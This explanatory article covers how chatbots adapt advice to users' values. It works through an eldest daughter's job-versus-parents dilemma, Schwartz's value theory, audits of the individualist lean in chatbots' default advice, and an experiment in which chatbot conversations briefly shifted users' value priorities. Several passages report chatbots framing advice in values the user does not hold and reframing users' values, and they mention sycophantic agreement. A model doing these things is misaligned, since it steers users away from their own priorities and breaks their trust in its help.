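# Adapting chatbot answers to users' values, and the risk of misreading what users want

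## What it means for a chatbot to adapt to a user's values

Hundreds of millions of people now ask chatbots about careers, marriages, illness and family quarrels as well as questions of fact, according to *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), a study of cultural bias in chatbot advice. A good answer to many of these questions depends on what matters to the person asking. Developers and researchers have therefore begun to build systems that adapt their answers to information about the individual user, which is called personalisation. Some of these systems adapt to the user's values. The two main risks are that the system misreads what the user wants from the conversation or frames the matter in values the user does not hold.

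### The eldest child's dilemma

An eldest daughter has a job offer abroad that would greatly advance her career. Her ageing parents need support, and her family expects the eldest child to provide it. She explains this to a chatbot and asks what she should do.

Suppose the chatbot replies that this is a hard choice with no wrong answer and acknowledges how much she cares for her parents. It then suggests that she picture where she wants to be in ten years, look into paid carers and regular video calls, and notice whether guilt is driving her. The reply is even-handed in tone and not disrespectful to her parents, but it treats the job as her future and her parents as arrangements to make and a feeling to manage. A second chatbot, just as courteous, might suggest that she talk to her parents and siblings before she answers the firm, and bear in mind that other jobs will come along but she won't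 get these years with her parents again. This reply puts her parents first and fits the job around them.

Neither reply tells her what to do, but each favors some values over others. The first is individualist because it gives more weight to personal choice, and the second is collectivist because it gives more weight to family, community and authority. A system's default value framing is the set of considerations and weights it uses when it has no information about the user.

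The recommendation alone reveals little about the framing, because different reasons can support the same choice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes a senior finance employee, with a partner and two children, who is offered an art residency in another city, and it gives two sets of reasons for each option. The employee could take the residency because a life should reflect one's own choices, or because the family's safety depends on a future the employee can sustain physically and mentally. The employee could stay because the family needs steadiness, or to keep the freedom to decide when and how to begin an art career instead of giving in to a 48-hour deadline. Similarly, the eldest daughter might go abroad because the salary would pay for her parents' care, or stay because she has decided, against everyone's advice, that this is the life she wants.

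Conflicts like hers are fairly common in real use. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) sampled 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and found a tension between values in 25% of the requests for personal advice.

### Value, preference, belief and intent

A value is something a person considers important across many situations, such as family duty or independence. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory much of this research borrows, described values for the European Social Survey (2023) as deep-rooted, abstract orientations that underlie people's opinions and actions. The daughter's sense of duty fits that description because it existed before the job offer and probably also shapes how she spends her holidays and money. Her value priorities are the relative weights she gives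 to values that compete in a decision, here duty and independence.

*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) separates values from beliefs, which concern what a person takes to be true, and from preferences, which are choices of one thing over another. The daughter's view that her brother could not cope with their parents alone is a belief, and her wish to take the job rather than stay is a preference. Not everyone in the field uses the terms this way. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), for example, describe values themselves as beliefs about the importance of desirable goals. The distinction is still useful, because a month in which the brother coped well would overturn the daughter's belief about him without changing her view that family matters.

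A preference is weak evidence of a value. If the daughter takes the job, a system might record independence as her most important value when she is taking it to pay for a nurse. And if she learns that the firm would let her start a year later, her preference may change even though her values haven't.

Intent is what the user wants from a particular request, including the goal behind its wording. A user who asks "What should I do?" may want a verdict, things to consider, or practical help with something they have already half decided.

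A chatbot can understand a user's values and still misread what she wants from it. Suppose it knows from earlier conversations that the daughter puts family first. She writes that the firm wants an answer by Friday, that her parents need her until spring, and that she doesn't know what to do. She wants help with a letter asking for a later start. The chatbot instead weighs up the whole decision and concludes, for reasons she would accept, that she should stay at home. This answer doesn't help her with the letter.

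A chatbot can also understand a request but apply somebody else's values. This time the user does want the two options compared, and the chatbot compares them clearly and at a sensible length, but it judges them by personal growth, healthy boundaries and freedom from guilt, which are not her standards. Knowing her values better would not have produced the letter she wanted earlier, and a closer reading of her request might not have improved this comparison. The error about values is probably harder for a user to catch, because she may take the unfamiliar terms for neutral ones, whereas she can see when a letter is missing.

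### Schwartz's circle of values

To check an answer against a user's values, researchers need to describe both in the same terms. Yun and colleagues use the terms of Schwartz's theory of basic values, as do Poole and Jahanbakhsh. Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, derives values from three requirements of human survival: the biological needs of individuals, coordination between people, and the welfare of groups. Because every society faces these requirements, he expects people everywhere to recognise the values that follow from them. His 1992 theory had ten values. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divided these more finely into 19, which fall into four higher-order groups.

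| Higher-order group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction in thought (forming one's own ideas); self-direction in action (deciding what one does); stimulation; hedonism, which borders on self-enhancement |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement (success by social standards); power over people; power over resources; face (protecting one's public image), which borders on conservation |
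| Conservation | Personal security; societal security; tradition; conformity to rules; interpersonal conformity (not upsetting others); humility, which borders on self-transcendence |
| Self-transcendence | Caring for people close to one; dependability towards them; concern for equality and justice; protection of nature; tolerance |

The values form a circle. Neighbouring values share a motive, so a single action can serve both. Moving abroad, for example, could satisfy self-direction and stimulation. Values on opposite sides conflict, so a person who pursues one usually has to give up some of the other. Openness to change is opposite conservation, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence. The circle is continuous, so the number of segments is a matter of convenience. Schwartz and his co-authors also caution that the distances around it may be unequal, so values drawn directly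 opposite each other may not be the ones that conflict most.

Another division splits the circle into a half with a personal focus and a half with a social focus. Personal-focus values, which run from self-direction through achievement and power to personal security, concern outcomes for oneself. Social-focus values, which include societal security, tradition, caring and tolerance, concern outcomes for other people or for institutions. The conservation group falls in both halves because it includes both personal and societal security.

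The job offer fits easily under self-direction in action, stimulation and achievement, but duty to the parents is harder to place because none of the 19 values is family duty. Looking after people close to one belongs to caring, keeping up family customs belongs to tradition, and Schwartz and colleagues put an older survey item about honouring one's parents under interpersonal conformity. Two eldest daughters who feel equally bound to stay could therefore have quite different scores, and would need different advice, if one is devoted to her parents and the other dreads upsetting them.

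### From questionnaire to value profile

The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) is the usual way to measure the values in the theory. Its revised form has 57 one-sentence portraits of imaginary people, three for each value. A typical portrait for conformity in this family of questionnaires reads "It is important to her never to annoy anyone." Respondents rate how similar each person is to themselves, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). The questionnaire doesn't use the word "values", which suits people who have never put their values into words.

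Scoring has two steps. The researcher averages the three ratings for each value, then subtracts the respondent's average rating over the whole questionnaire:

centred score for a value = average of its three ratings − average of all 57 ratings

The resulting 19 scores are a value profile, a record of one person's value priorities. A profile can also be written in words. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the questionnaire covered only three values, with nine portraits in all, and two eldest daughters filled it in.

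| | First daughter, average rating | First daughter, centred | Second daughter, average rating | Second daughter, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction in action | 5 | 0 | 5 | +1 |
| Caring | 6 | +1 | 4 | 0 |
| Tradition | 4 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| All nine portraits | 5 | | 4 | |

Both women gave self-direction a 5, which is average among the first woman's values, below caring, but the highest of the second woman's. Centring removes the difference between people who rate everything high and people who rarely give high ratings. It also reflects the view, explained by GESIS, a German social science institute that documents a shorter version of the questionnaire, that attitudes and behaviour depend more on the relative importance of opposing values than on the absolute importance of any one. Borg and Bardi cite the same reasoning from Schwartz, that people act on trade-offs. A negative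 score therefore doesn't mean that someone rejects a value. The first woman's score for tradition is −1, yet she rated those portraits 4, or "moderately like me".

Schwartz and Cieciuch tested the revised questionnaire on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. The values fell around the circle in the predicted order, and the questionnaire measured 15 of the 19 reliably in the vast majority of groups. These results support using such profiles to compare the order of people's priorities across cultures, but not to compare average scores between countries, which the two researchers warn can be biased. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, gave a Chinese version to 9,590 people and again found broadly the same circle, though some values were in culturally distinctive positions.

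Scores for one individual are less reliable than these samples may suggest, because each value rests on three ratings. Wang and colleagues report how consistently the three portraits for each value agree, using a coefficient with a maximum of 1. The coefficient was 0.81 for protection of nature but 0.55 for dependability, which means being someone your own people can rely on. Dependability is one of the values most at stake for an eldest child. A profile also describes a person in general, and Schwartz notes that priorities at work or within the family can differ from general ones. For example, a woman who guards her independence everywhere else may not do so with her parents.

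### Where adaptation enters a chatbot

Values can enter an answer at five points, and training is the earliest. In the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators rank candidate answers and developers adjust the model towards the higher-ranked ones. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that the annotators' judgments shape which answers the model tends to give, and that managers and clients often decide which values the annotators should prioritise. Some developers also train the model on a written set of principles, or "constitution". Poole and Jahanbakhsh point out that these methods usually produce a single pattern of behaviour for all users.

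The operator, meaning the company that puts the model into a product, then adds standing instructions. A career-coaching service might instruct the model to encourage ambition, and the eldest daughter would never see that instruction. She can also write her own settings, for instance that she is religious and likes blunt advice. Many chatbots store memories of past conversations, so the model may treat a complaint she made about her mother last March as evidence of what she wants now. In the current conversation, she may state her priorities outright or only use a passing phrase such as "as the eldest".

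Training and the operator's instructions affect everyone who uses the product. A user's settings, memories and conversation affect only the answers she gets, and they may well conflict. For example, her settings might put family first, while a complaint stored in memory seems to suggest the opposite.

### Value sensitive design and pluralistic alignment

The idea that designers should plan for people's values is older than chatbots. Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn developed value sensitive design at the University of Washington from the late 1980s and early 1990s. Designers who use this approach identify whom a technology will affect and where those people's values may conflict, study the people themselves, and examine how technical choices support or hinder their values. They repeat these steps as the design changes. They also consider indirect stakeholders, people a system affects even though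 they never use it. The daughter's parents are a clear example, since they will live with the outcome of a conversation they took no part in.

Two criticisms of value sensitive design also apply to chatbots. Le Dantec and colleagues objected that designers who start from a fixed list of values may overlook the values of the people they are designing for. This is a fair concern about any list that leaves out family duty. Manders-Huits argued that the approach defines values so loosely that preferences can pass for moral values. A system that infers people's values from their choices runs the same risk.

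Pluralistic alignment is a more recent idea from research on language models. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) argued that the usual training fits a model to the average preference and treats disagreement between people as noise. They proposed designing systems for people whose values differ, and defined three forms this could take.

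- Overton pluralism borrows its name from the political term for the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable. For a question *x*, let *W(x)* be the set of all reasonable answers, where an answer is reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The model should present the whole of *W(x)*. The daughter would read the case for going, the case for staying and the case for negotiating a later start.
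- In steerable pluralism, the model receives the question together with an attribute *a*, such as a value, a culture or a school of thought, and its answer must be consistent with *a* or follow from it. If *a* is "family duty comes first", the advice reasons from there.
- Distributional pluralism requires the model to give each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 60% of people in the daughter's country would tell her to stay, so should 60% of the model's answers.

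Under the distributional form, someone who asks once gets, in effect, a randomly chosen answer. Sorensen and colleagues recommend this form for other purposes, such as simulating a population or piloting a survey. Researchers disagree about which form suits which kind of question, but adapting to one user is closest to the steerable form. Sorensen and colleagues name customisation as an important use of that form. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, nevertheless treat individual personalisation as a neighbouring field, because a system could predict one person's preferences perfectly and still misrepresent the disagreements in the wider population.

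The steerable definition also takes the attribute as given. A model that reasons flawlessly from family duty meets the definition even if the daughter never held that value, so a developer who relies on the definition needs separate evidence that she holds the value.

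## Finding out which values a chatbot expresses by default

The values a chatbot expresses by default can persist after a developer tries to adapt it. A developer who hasn't measured those defaults can't tell whether an instruction such as "respect the user's culture" has changed anything. Researchers measure them by giving the chatbot a values survey, scoring its advice on dilemmas, or classifying the values it expresses in real conversations.

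### Giving the model a values survey

The survey method takes the least effort. A researcher asks the model questions from the World Values Survey (WVS), an international survey of beliefs and values, and compares its answers with national averages. Using this method, Atari and colleagues (2023) and Tao and colleagues (2024) both found that GPT models answered most like people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Those models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

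*Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 a larger survey of 55 questions, chosen because countries disagree about them. Claude's answers correlated most strongly with the averages for Germany (0.86), the Netherlands and New Zealand. The United States came 14th (0.77) and Libya last (0.28). On 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers, Claude's position was outside the range of all 90 countries.

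That last result is weaker than it sounds, because it compares a single respondent with national averages. For example, the question about whether people would object to drug addicts as neighbours has two possible answers, coded 1 and 2. The country averages run from 1.01 to 1.64, so either answer falls outside that range. The correlations are more informative because they depend on the pattern of answers across many questions.

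A model's answers may also depend on how the researcher asks. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's full text instead of its number. These superficial changes often shifted the answers more than differences between countries do.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put a number on the problem. They gave twelve models ten survey questions, varied the random seed and the wording of the instructions, and calculated a ratio for each model and question:

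noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across random seeds + spread across rewordings) ÷ spread between models

Suppose a model's answers to one question have a standard deviation of 0.4 across seeds and 0.8 across rewordings, while the models' average answers have a standard deviation of 1.0. The first two add up to 1.2 times the third, so a single run of the survey can't reliably distinguish that model from the rest. This ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of the 117 usable pairs of model and question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about whether homosexuality is justifiable in 25 of 29 rewordings. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same answer to that question all five times in Pourdavood's test, but he used the same wording each time.

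Nguyen and Ahmad also placed the models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which arranges countries along two dimensions, from traditional to secular values and from concern with survival to self-expression. A friendly or combative tone in the instructions moved one model by 2.4 units, which is comparable to the distance between real countries. Under neutral instructions, however, all ten models that could be placed fell in the self-expression half, including four Chinese models. These results are compatible because the "signal" in the ratio is the difference between models. A high ratio therefore weakens claims that one model is more Western than another, but it doesn't show whether all the models lean the same way.

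The other two models refused too many questions to be given a position. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, never answered the questions on homosexuality and abortion, which are among the questions that best separate cultures. Most of the twelve models were also small. Surveys can therefore support a rough claim about direction, but precise coordinates are unreliable. Surveys also can't show what a model would tell an eldest daughter with a job offer abroad, because the weight it gives family duty in advice may differ from its rating on a scale.

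### Posing dilemmas and scoring the advice

Pruthvinath Jeripity Venkata's audit of April 2026, *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, measures the advice itself. It uses ten dilemmas that end with "What should I do?" The user is:

- failing a degree that the parents chose and paid for
- under pressure to give up a job after marriage
- sure that a manager's decision is wrong
- unmoved by a match the family has arranged
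- in an unhappy marriage with young children
- the eldest child, with a career opportunity abroad and ageing parents
- facing a family that opposes therapy
- torn between a religious event and a professional one
- doubtful about a doctor's prescription
- aware that a relative is harming people outside the family.

The audit put these to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, without a system prompt and with random sampling switched off. The users came from ten countries, and the audit gives the number of languages as seven, although its table of countries lists nine including English. Four conditions separate the effect of the language from the effect of a stated country:

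1. English, with no country stated (United States only)
2. the country's own language, with no country stated
3. the country's own language, plus a sentence such as "I am from India"
4. English, plus the same sentence.

Condition 1 produced 30 answers, from ten dilemmas and three models. The other three conditions, across nine countries, produced 810, which makes 840 in all. Two further language models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, acted as judges and rated each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). The audit averaged their ratings and subtracted an anchor, which is the country's average answer to a related WVS question, converted to the same 1 to 5 scale:

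gap = judges' average score − survey anchor

In the audit's example, an Indian woman's husband expects her to give up her job. If the advice scores 3.9 and the Indian anchor is 2.08, the gap is +1.82, so the advice is more individualist than the survey would predict.

The average gap across all 840 answers was +0.76. It was +0.92 for GPT-5.4, +0.89 for Claude and +0.46 for Gemini. The table gives the average scores in each condition. Its last column gives each country's rounded gap, calculated from the audit's tables of scores and anchors.

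| Country | Own language, no country stated | Own language, country stated | English, country stated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria (English throughout) | 4.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 | +1.9 |
| Russia | 4.02 | 4.00 | 3.85 | +1.2 |
| China | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 | +1.2 |
| Brazil | 4.10 | 4.27 | 4.02 | +0.9 |
| India | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 | +0.8 |
| Germany | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 | +0.7 |
| United States | 4.23 | – | – | +0.6 |
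| South Korea | 3.98 | 3.87 | 3.77 | +0.5 |
| Mexico | 4.05 | 3.52 | 3.50 | +0.2 |
| Japan | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.50 | −0.4 |

The audit describes the gaps for Nigeria (+1.85) and India (+0.82) as the largest, but its figures show larger gaps for Russia, China and Brazil than for India. Japan (−0.43) is the only country where the advice was more collectivist than the survey. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to training text that preserves an outdated picture of a hierarchical, group-minded Japan.

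The gaps were largest for women's careers after marriage (+1.85) and arranged marriage (+1.78). The gap was negative only for the dilemma about the manager (−0.26), where the models tended to advise caution.

Language affected the three models differently. With the country stated in both cases, Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist in the user's own language than in English, while Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4 showed no significant difference. The effects for Claude and Gemini are small and look less secure after correcting for three tests, since Claude's p-value (0.017) is right at the stricter threshold and Gemini's (0.034) is above it.

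### How much of the audit holds up

The two judges' scores correlate at 0.575, so they share about a third of their variation. Averaging the scores reduces random disagreement between the judges but can't remove a bias they share, and no human rated the answers. The instructions also told the judges which country the user came from, so they might have scored the same words differently for a Nigerian and an American. Nigerian prompts in English with no country stated provide a check on this, because they should be identical to the American ones. The answers scored 4.17 and 4.23, so the country label seems to have made little difference to the judges, at least in that case.

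The link from dilemmas to survey questions is a more serious problem. As a test of this link in the audit, GPT-4o matched each dilemma to one of the same five survey variables. It agreed with the original links on seven of the ten dilemmas, for a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.62. This test can't detect mislabeled survey questions, and the World Values Survey questionnaire suggests that several are mislabeled.

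| Item | Topic according to the audit | What the questionnaire asks |
|---|---|---|
| Q6 | Religion | How important religion is in the respondent's life |
| Q31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives than women |
| Q45 | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good or bad |
| Q71 | Authority | How much confidence the respondent has in the government |
| Q75 | Gender roles | How much confidence the respondent has in universities |

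Only the religion item clearly matches. The audit might have used the right questions and misprinted their numbers. If the printed numbers are correct, the audit compared advice about a wife's job with her country's confidence in universities, and the large gaps for marriage and women's careers mean very little.

Even with the right questions, the two scales would not be equivalent. A judge's 3 means "balanced", while a survey score of 3 is a national average converted to the midpoint of the scale. The conversion is also doubtful. According to the audit, it used the endpoints of each answer scale, but Germany's anchor for Q31 is exactly 5.00, which would require every German respondent to disagree strongly that men make better executives. The conversion probably stretched the range between the lowest and highest country averages instead, which would make each anchor depend on the other countries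 in the calculation.

The worked example also uses the wrong anchor for India. It uses 2.08, which is India's average over all five survey items, but the audit's table gives 1.00 for that dilemma. With the table's anchor, the same advice would produce a gap of +2.90. The published country gaps do follow from the table, so the mistake seems to be confined to the example.

The scale problem also weakens the claim that the gaps show a Western bias. The gap is about +0.65 for Americans and +0.68 for Germans, not far below the gap for Indians. Either the models are more individualist than Western users too, or the judges' scale runs higher than the survey's.

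Japan's reversal depends heavily on the survey anchor. Averaged over the five items, Japan scores as more individualist (4.07) than the United States (3.52), largely because it scores 5.00 on both religion and Q45. But a person can be secular and wary of authority and still put family first. The advice to Japanese users scored close to the advice to users in China and South Korea. The theory about stereotypes may be right, but a negative gap against this anchor is poor evidence for it.

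In the dilemmas, which the audit describes as symmetrical, the newly married woman writes "I do not want to give up my career", and the student hates the degree and feels suffocated. An adviser who takes these users at their word will give answers that score as individualist. Some of the measured lean could therefore come from responding to what the users said they wanted.

Comparisons that leave out the anchor are safer. Adding the user's country to a prompt in the same language lowered the average score from 3.94 to 3.74, and the score fell in seven of the nine countries. So the models adjust to a stated country, usually by giving more collectivist advice. Advice to Indian users was the least individualist in every condition, close to the judges' neutral point. The models were also more cautious about contradicting a boss than about contradicting a doctor. This comparison is safe too, because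 the dilemmas about the manager, the doctor and the parents' choice of degree share one anchor, so differences between their gaps come from the advice alone. It is unknown whether the models were more cautious than local people.

The finding about the default's general direction probably holds too. Most country averages lie between 3.5 and 4.4, above the judges' neutral point. DeepSeek-V3 also rated the answers separately for personal autonomy and family orientation, giving them about 4.5 and 2.8 out of 5. These scores don't depend on the survey, but they do depend on language models applying a sensible standard for "balanced".

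When Pourdavood rewrote his 55 survey questions as requests for advice, stating a country had a different effect. He opened each request with a sentence such as "I'm writing to you from Egypt", repeating this for twelve countries, and a judge placed Claude's advice on the original survey scale. In 75% of the cases where he could compare the advice with a country's survey answers, naming the country did not change where the advice fell on the scale. The average effect was 0.108 standard deviations, below the 0.2 that researchers conventionally call small. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4 itself, though a human who rated 40 of the answers agreed with it closely.

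The two studies may have measured different things. Pourdavood's judge looked for a stance on a particular issue, such as whether abortion is justifiable, while the April judges rated how individualist the whole answer was. An answer can say more about the family without changing its recommendation. The studies also used different dilemmas and different versions of Claude, so this explanation is tentative. Scoring the recommendation separately from the framing would help a developer see whether a stated country changes the advice.

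### Choosing among ready-made answers

*CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam, 2026) gave 17 models 2,182 dilemmas about family, work, education and other everyday matters. Each dilemma came with ten one-sentence answers, one for each cultural region in GLOBE, a study of 62 societies. The answers didn't name their regions, and the researchers balanced their order. A model with no preference would choose each region's answer 10% of the time. This design avoids both the survey anchor and the scoring of free text.

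All 17 models chose the Nordic answer most often. They chose it 20.2% of the time on average, ranging from 16.1% for Cohere's Command R to 30.6% for Claude 4 Sonnet. The preference held in all seven subject areas and was strongest for family dilemmas, at 23.9%. The models chose the answer for Germanic Europe second most often (12.4%), and those for Eastern Europe (5.6%) and for the Middle East and North Africa (5.8%) least often.

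These figures only loosely fit the label "Western". Sub-Saharan Africa (11.5%) ranked slightly above the English-speaking region (11.3%). The models also justified their choices by loyalty to family or close groups more often than by any other GLOBE dimension, in 38.2% of explanations. Rahman and Salam describe the Nordic answers as egalitarian and consensus-seeking, which is not the same as individualist, so a model could choose them and still give weight to family.

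The main weakness is that OpenAI's o3 model wrote all the answers. Five reviewers and a meta-reviewer checked that each was reasonable for its region, but no sample of people from those regions chose among them. If o3 wrote more appealing advice when imitating Scandinavians, readers everywhere might pick the Nordic option because of the writing rather than the values. The prompts were also only in English. Choosing from a list shows which of ten answers a model picks, which may differ from what it would write itself.

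### Classifying values in real conversations

Surveys and dilemmas are artificial. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues instead studied the values Anthropic's Claude expresses in conversations with real users. They sampled 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answer called for judgment and not just facts. A Claude model then labelled the values in each conversation. Human reviewers checked a sample and accepted 98.8% of its labels.

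The method found 3,307 values. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). Many are not values in Schwartz's sense, because Huang and colleagues counted any consideration that seemed to shape an answer, including clarity. Their findings about particular topics are more relevant to advice. When users asked about relationships, "healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect" appeared far more often than in other conversations. "Filial piety" also appeared, but it was among the rare values.

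In about 43% of conversations, Claude supported the values that users expressed, and in 3% it strongly resisted them. In another 6.6%, it reframed them by acknowledging the user's concern and then suggesting a different way of seeing it. Reframing was especially common in conversations about relationships and mental health.

Real conversations show which values come up in practice and how often, which no set of ten dilemmas can. They are much worse for isolating a default, because the user's words influence the answer. In a fifth of the supportive exchanges, the user and Claude expressed the same value. Huang and colleagues recorded a user's value only if the user stated it outright, but they included values that Claude merely implied. An eldest daughter who described her parents' needs but never said that duty matters to her would be recorded as expressing no such value. The results were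 not broken down by country, so they can't show whether Claude's values lean Western. This method also requires a company's private usage data and can't be used before a model's release.

### Where the defaults come from

Researchers usually offer three explanations for a chatbot's default values: the text the model learns from, the people who rate its answers, and the written principles that guide some training. The evidence for each is indirect.

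The oldest explanation for chatbots' default values is their training text. Much of it is English, and Jeripity Venkata points out that self-help books and relationship forums tend to be individualist. If training text were the only cause, models trained on other languages should express different values. Nguyen and Ahmad found that three Chinese-developed Qwen models still fell in the self-expression half of the map. AceGPT, a model with additional training on Arabic, refused too many questions to be placed on it. The Qwen result is only modest evidence against the explanation, because all the questions were in English and might have drawn out what the models had learned from English text.

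Later stages of training probably matter too. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) cites earlier work by Sorensen and colleagues in which models trained only to predict text reflected the values of different countries better than models with further training. In *CCD-Bench*, models from the same developer made similar choices, while the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen fell into different groups. This suggests that a company's methods have an influence, although a company may also reuse training text from one version to the next.

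That influence may come through human raters. Jeripity Venkata suggests that most raters come from English-speaking, individualist societies and may find advice about autonomy more helpful. This is plausible, but the audit has no data on who the raters were or how they judged such advice. The comparison with less-trained models can't show whether raters are responsible either, because the further training may combine ratings with written principles.

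Pourdavood argues that written principles explain why many of Claude's answers lay at the ends of the survey scale. Anthropic trains Claude partly on a constitution, with instructions such as "choose the response that is least discriminatory". Consistently applying an instruction to choose the *least* or the *most* of something should push a model towards the ends of a scale. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 gave nearly the same answers, with a correlation of 0.96. But both models come from one company and probably share much of their training text, so the similarity can't show which part of the training was responsible.

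Comparisons with other companies' models give mixed evidence on whether Claude's constitution is the main cause of individualist advice. Claude 4 Sonnet had the strongest Nordic preference in *CCD-Bench*, as that explanation would predict. But one would also expect Claude to stand out in the April audit, where it had almost the same average gap as GPT-5.4. The scale problem doesn't affect that comparison, because the audit used the same anchors for both models. To separate the causes, a developer would have to start from one text-trained model, change only the raters or only the principles, and audit the resulting versions with the same dilemmas.

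## What a default framing does to the people who receive it

A chatbot can lean towards individualism without making its users more individualist. The eldest daughter might read that guilt is driving her, disagree, and carry on planning around her parents. Audits of chatbot output can't show whether users respond this way, because they only examine the text. Even if a survey found that frequent users value independence more than other people do, it wouldn't show that the chatbot had changed them, because independent people might be keener on chatbots.

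### What an experiment has to include

Researchers who want to show an effect on users need to assign people to the chatbot at random, so that the groups differ only by chance at the start. They also need a control group, since thinking about a dilemma or filling in a questionnaire can itself change how people rate their values. Both groups report their values before and after, and the effect is the difference between the two changes:

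effect = (chatbot group after − before) − (control group after − before)

If the chatbot group moves from −0.4 to +0.2 and the control group from −0.4 to −0.2, the effect is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. A later measurement shows whether the change lasted.

A study that compares chatbot users with a group that does nothing measures the effect of the whole experience, including the time spent thinking. Isolating the effect of the framing would require both groups to talk to similar chatbots that give the same facts and differ only in the values they emphasise.

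### A thinking partner that recommends nothing

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested something close to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 200 American adults to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or a control group, 50 to each. Everyone worked through three real dilemmas posted on Reddit, in varying order. In one, the writer must choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where a partner is happy. In another, a stepfather wants a teenager with a sports scholarship to study law for the sake of the family's reputation. In the third, which is close to the eldest daughter's, a 23-year-old has signed a lease two hours away but pays half the household's rent and does most of the caring for a disabled younger sibling.

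For each dilemma, participants wrote at least 30 words of advice and then completed a different third of the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, with one portrait for each of the 19 values. In a separate trial with 100 people, the three parts had given similar scores for the four higher-order groups of values.

Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma. For the second, three of the groups talked to their chatbot for up to ten minutes before writing. Its instructions described it as a "thinking partner" and barred it from recommending an action or advocating values. Every conversation opened with the same request for the main things worth weighing, so that the chatbot couldn't begin with the sycophantic move of agreeing with what the participant already thought. The control group read a fixed text of about 350 words on the same screen. The researchers had compiled this text from the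 three models' restatements of considerations already in the dilemma.

The main measure uses the division of Schwartz's circle into personal and social halves:

personal focus = average rating of the openness-to-change and self-enhancement portraits − average rating of the conservation and self-transcendence portraits

All four groups started a little below zero, on the social side. After the conversation, personal focus had risen more in the chatbot groups than in the control group, by 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini. Dividing these figures by 0.84, the standard deviation of the scores at the start, gives effect sizes (d) of 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect. Rahman and colleagues note that experiments designed to change people's values, for instance by asking them to argue for a particular value, have effects of about this size.

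Most of the rise came from participants rating self-enhancement values, meaning achievement and power, higher than before. Their ratings for self-transcendence changed little, so there is no sign that they cared much less about other people.

The shift soon faded. After the third dilemma, which took about six minutes, the chatbot groups differed from the control group by −0.06 to +0.08 points, and none of the differences was significant. About a third of the gap closed because the control group's personal focus kept rising, and the rest closed because the chatbot groups' personal focus fell back. Even a brief shift could matter if the eldest daughter writes to the firm while it lasts. It could also mislead a developer who asks her to fill in a values questionnaire right after a chat.

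Participants carried words and ideas from the conversation into their advice. Their advice resembled the messages their chatbot had sent them more closely than those it had sent someone else about the same dilemma. But the advice within each group did not become more alike, probably because each conversation followed the participant's own questions. Rahman and colleagues didn't score which option the advice favoured, so it is unknown whether the shift changed what anyone recommended.

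Participants' opinions of the chatbot did not predict how much their priorities shifted. Seven ratings, including trust, likeability and answer quality, together explained 7.5% of the variation in the shift, which was not statistically significant. A sample of 150 could miss a modest link. Still, a company that relied on satisfaction scores would have had little warning that its users' priorities had changed.

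### What could explain the shift

The result is solid evidence that conversation had an effect beyond reading, but weaker evidence that the chatbots' own values were responsible. The control group also read AI-written text, so if that text moved people too, the comparison understates the total effect of AI framing. The chatbot groups also spent longer on the second dilemma, 12 to 14 minutes compared with about nine for the control group. Perhaps people give ambition more weight after a few extra minutes discussing a job or a scholarship, whoever they talk to. A control group that talked to a human, or to a chatbot with a different lean, would help separate the effect of the chatbots' values from the effect of discussion itself.

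Rahman and colleagues link the direction of the shift to the Western lean that audits find in chatbots' output. The two only partly match, because audits mostly report an emphasis on autonomy, which belongs to openness to change rather than self-enhancement. An eldest daughter who comes to care more about making her own decision might still decide to stay, but caring more about income and status would give her a new reason to go.

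Some research on output even points the other way. Shahid, Zhang and Vashistha (2025), in *LLMs Homogenize Values in Constructive Arguments on Value-Laden Topics*, collected comments on same-sex marriage and Islam from people in India and the United States, and had GPT-4 rewrite them constructively. The rewrites put less emphasis on tradition and security and more on benevolence and universalism, the two values that make up self-transcendence in Schwartz's original theory. If chatbots simply passed on values like these, Rahman's participants should have moved away from self-enhancement. GPT-4 is an older model and rewriting is a different task, so the study doesn't rule out transmission, but it makes such direct transmission less likely.

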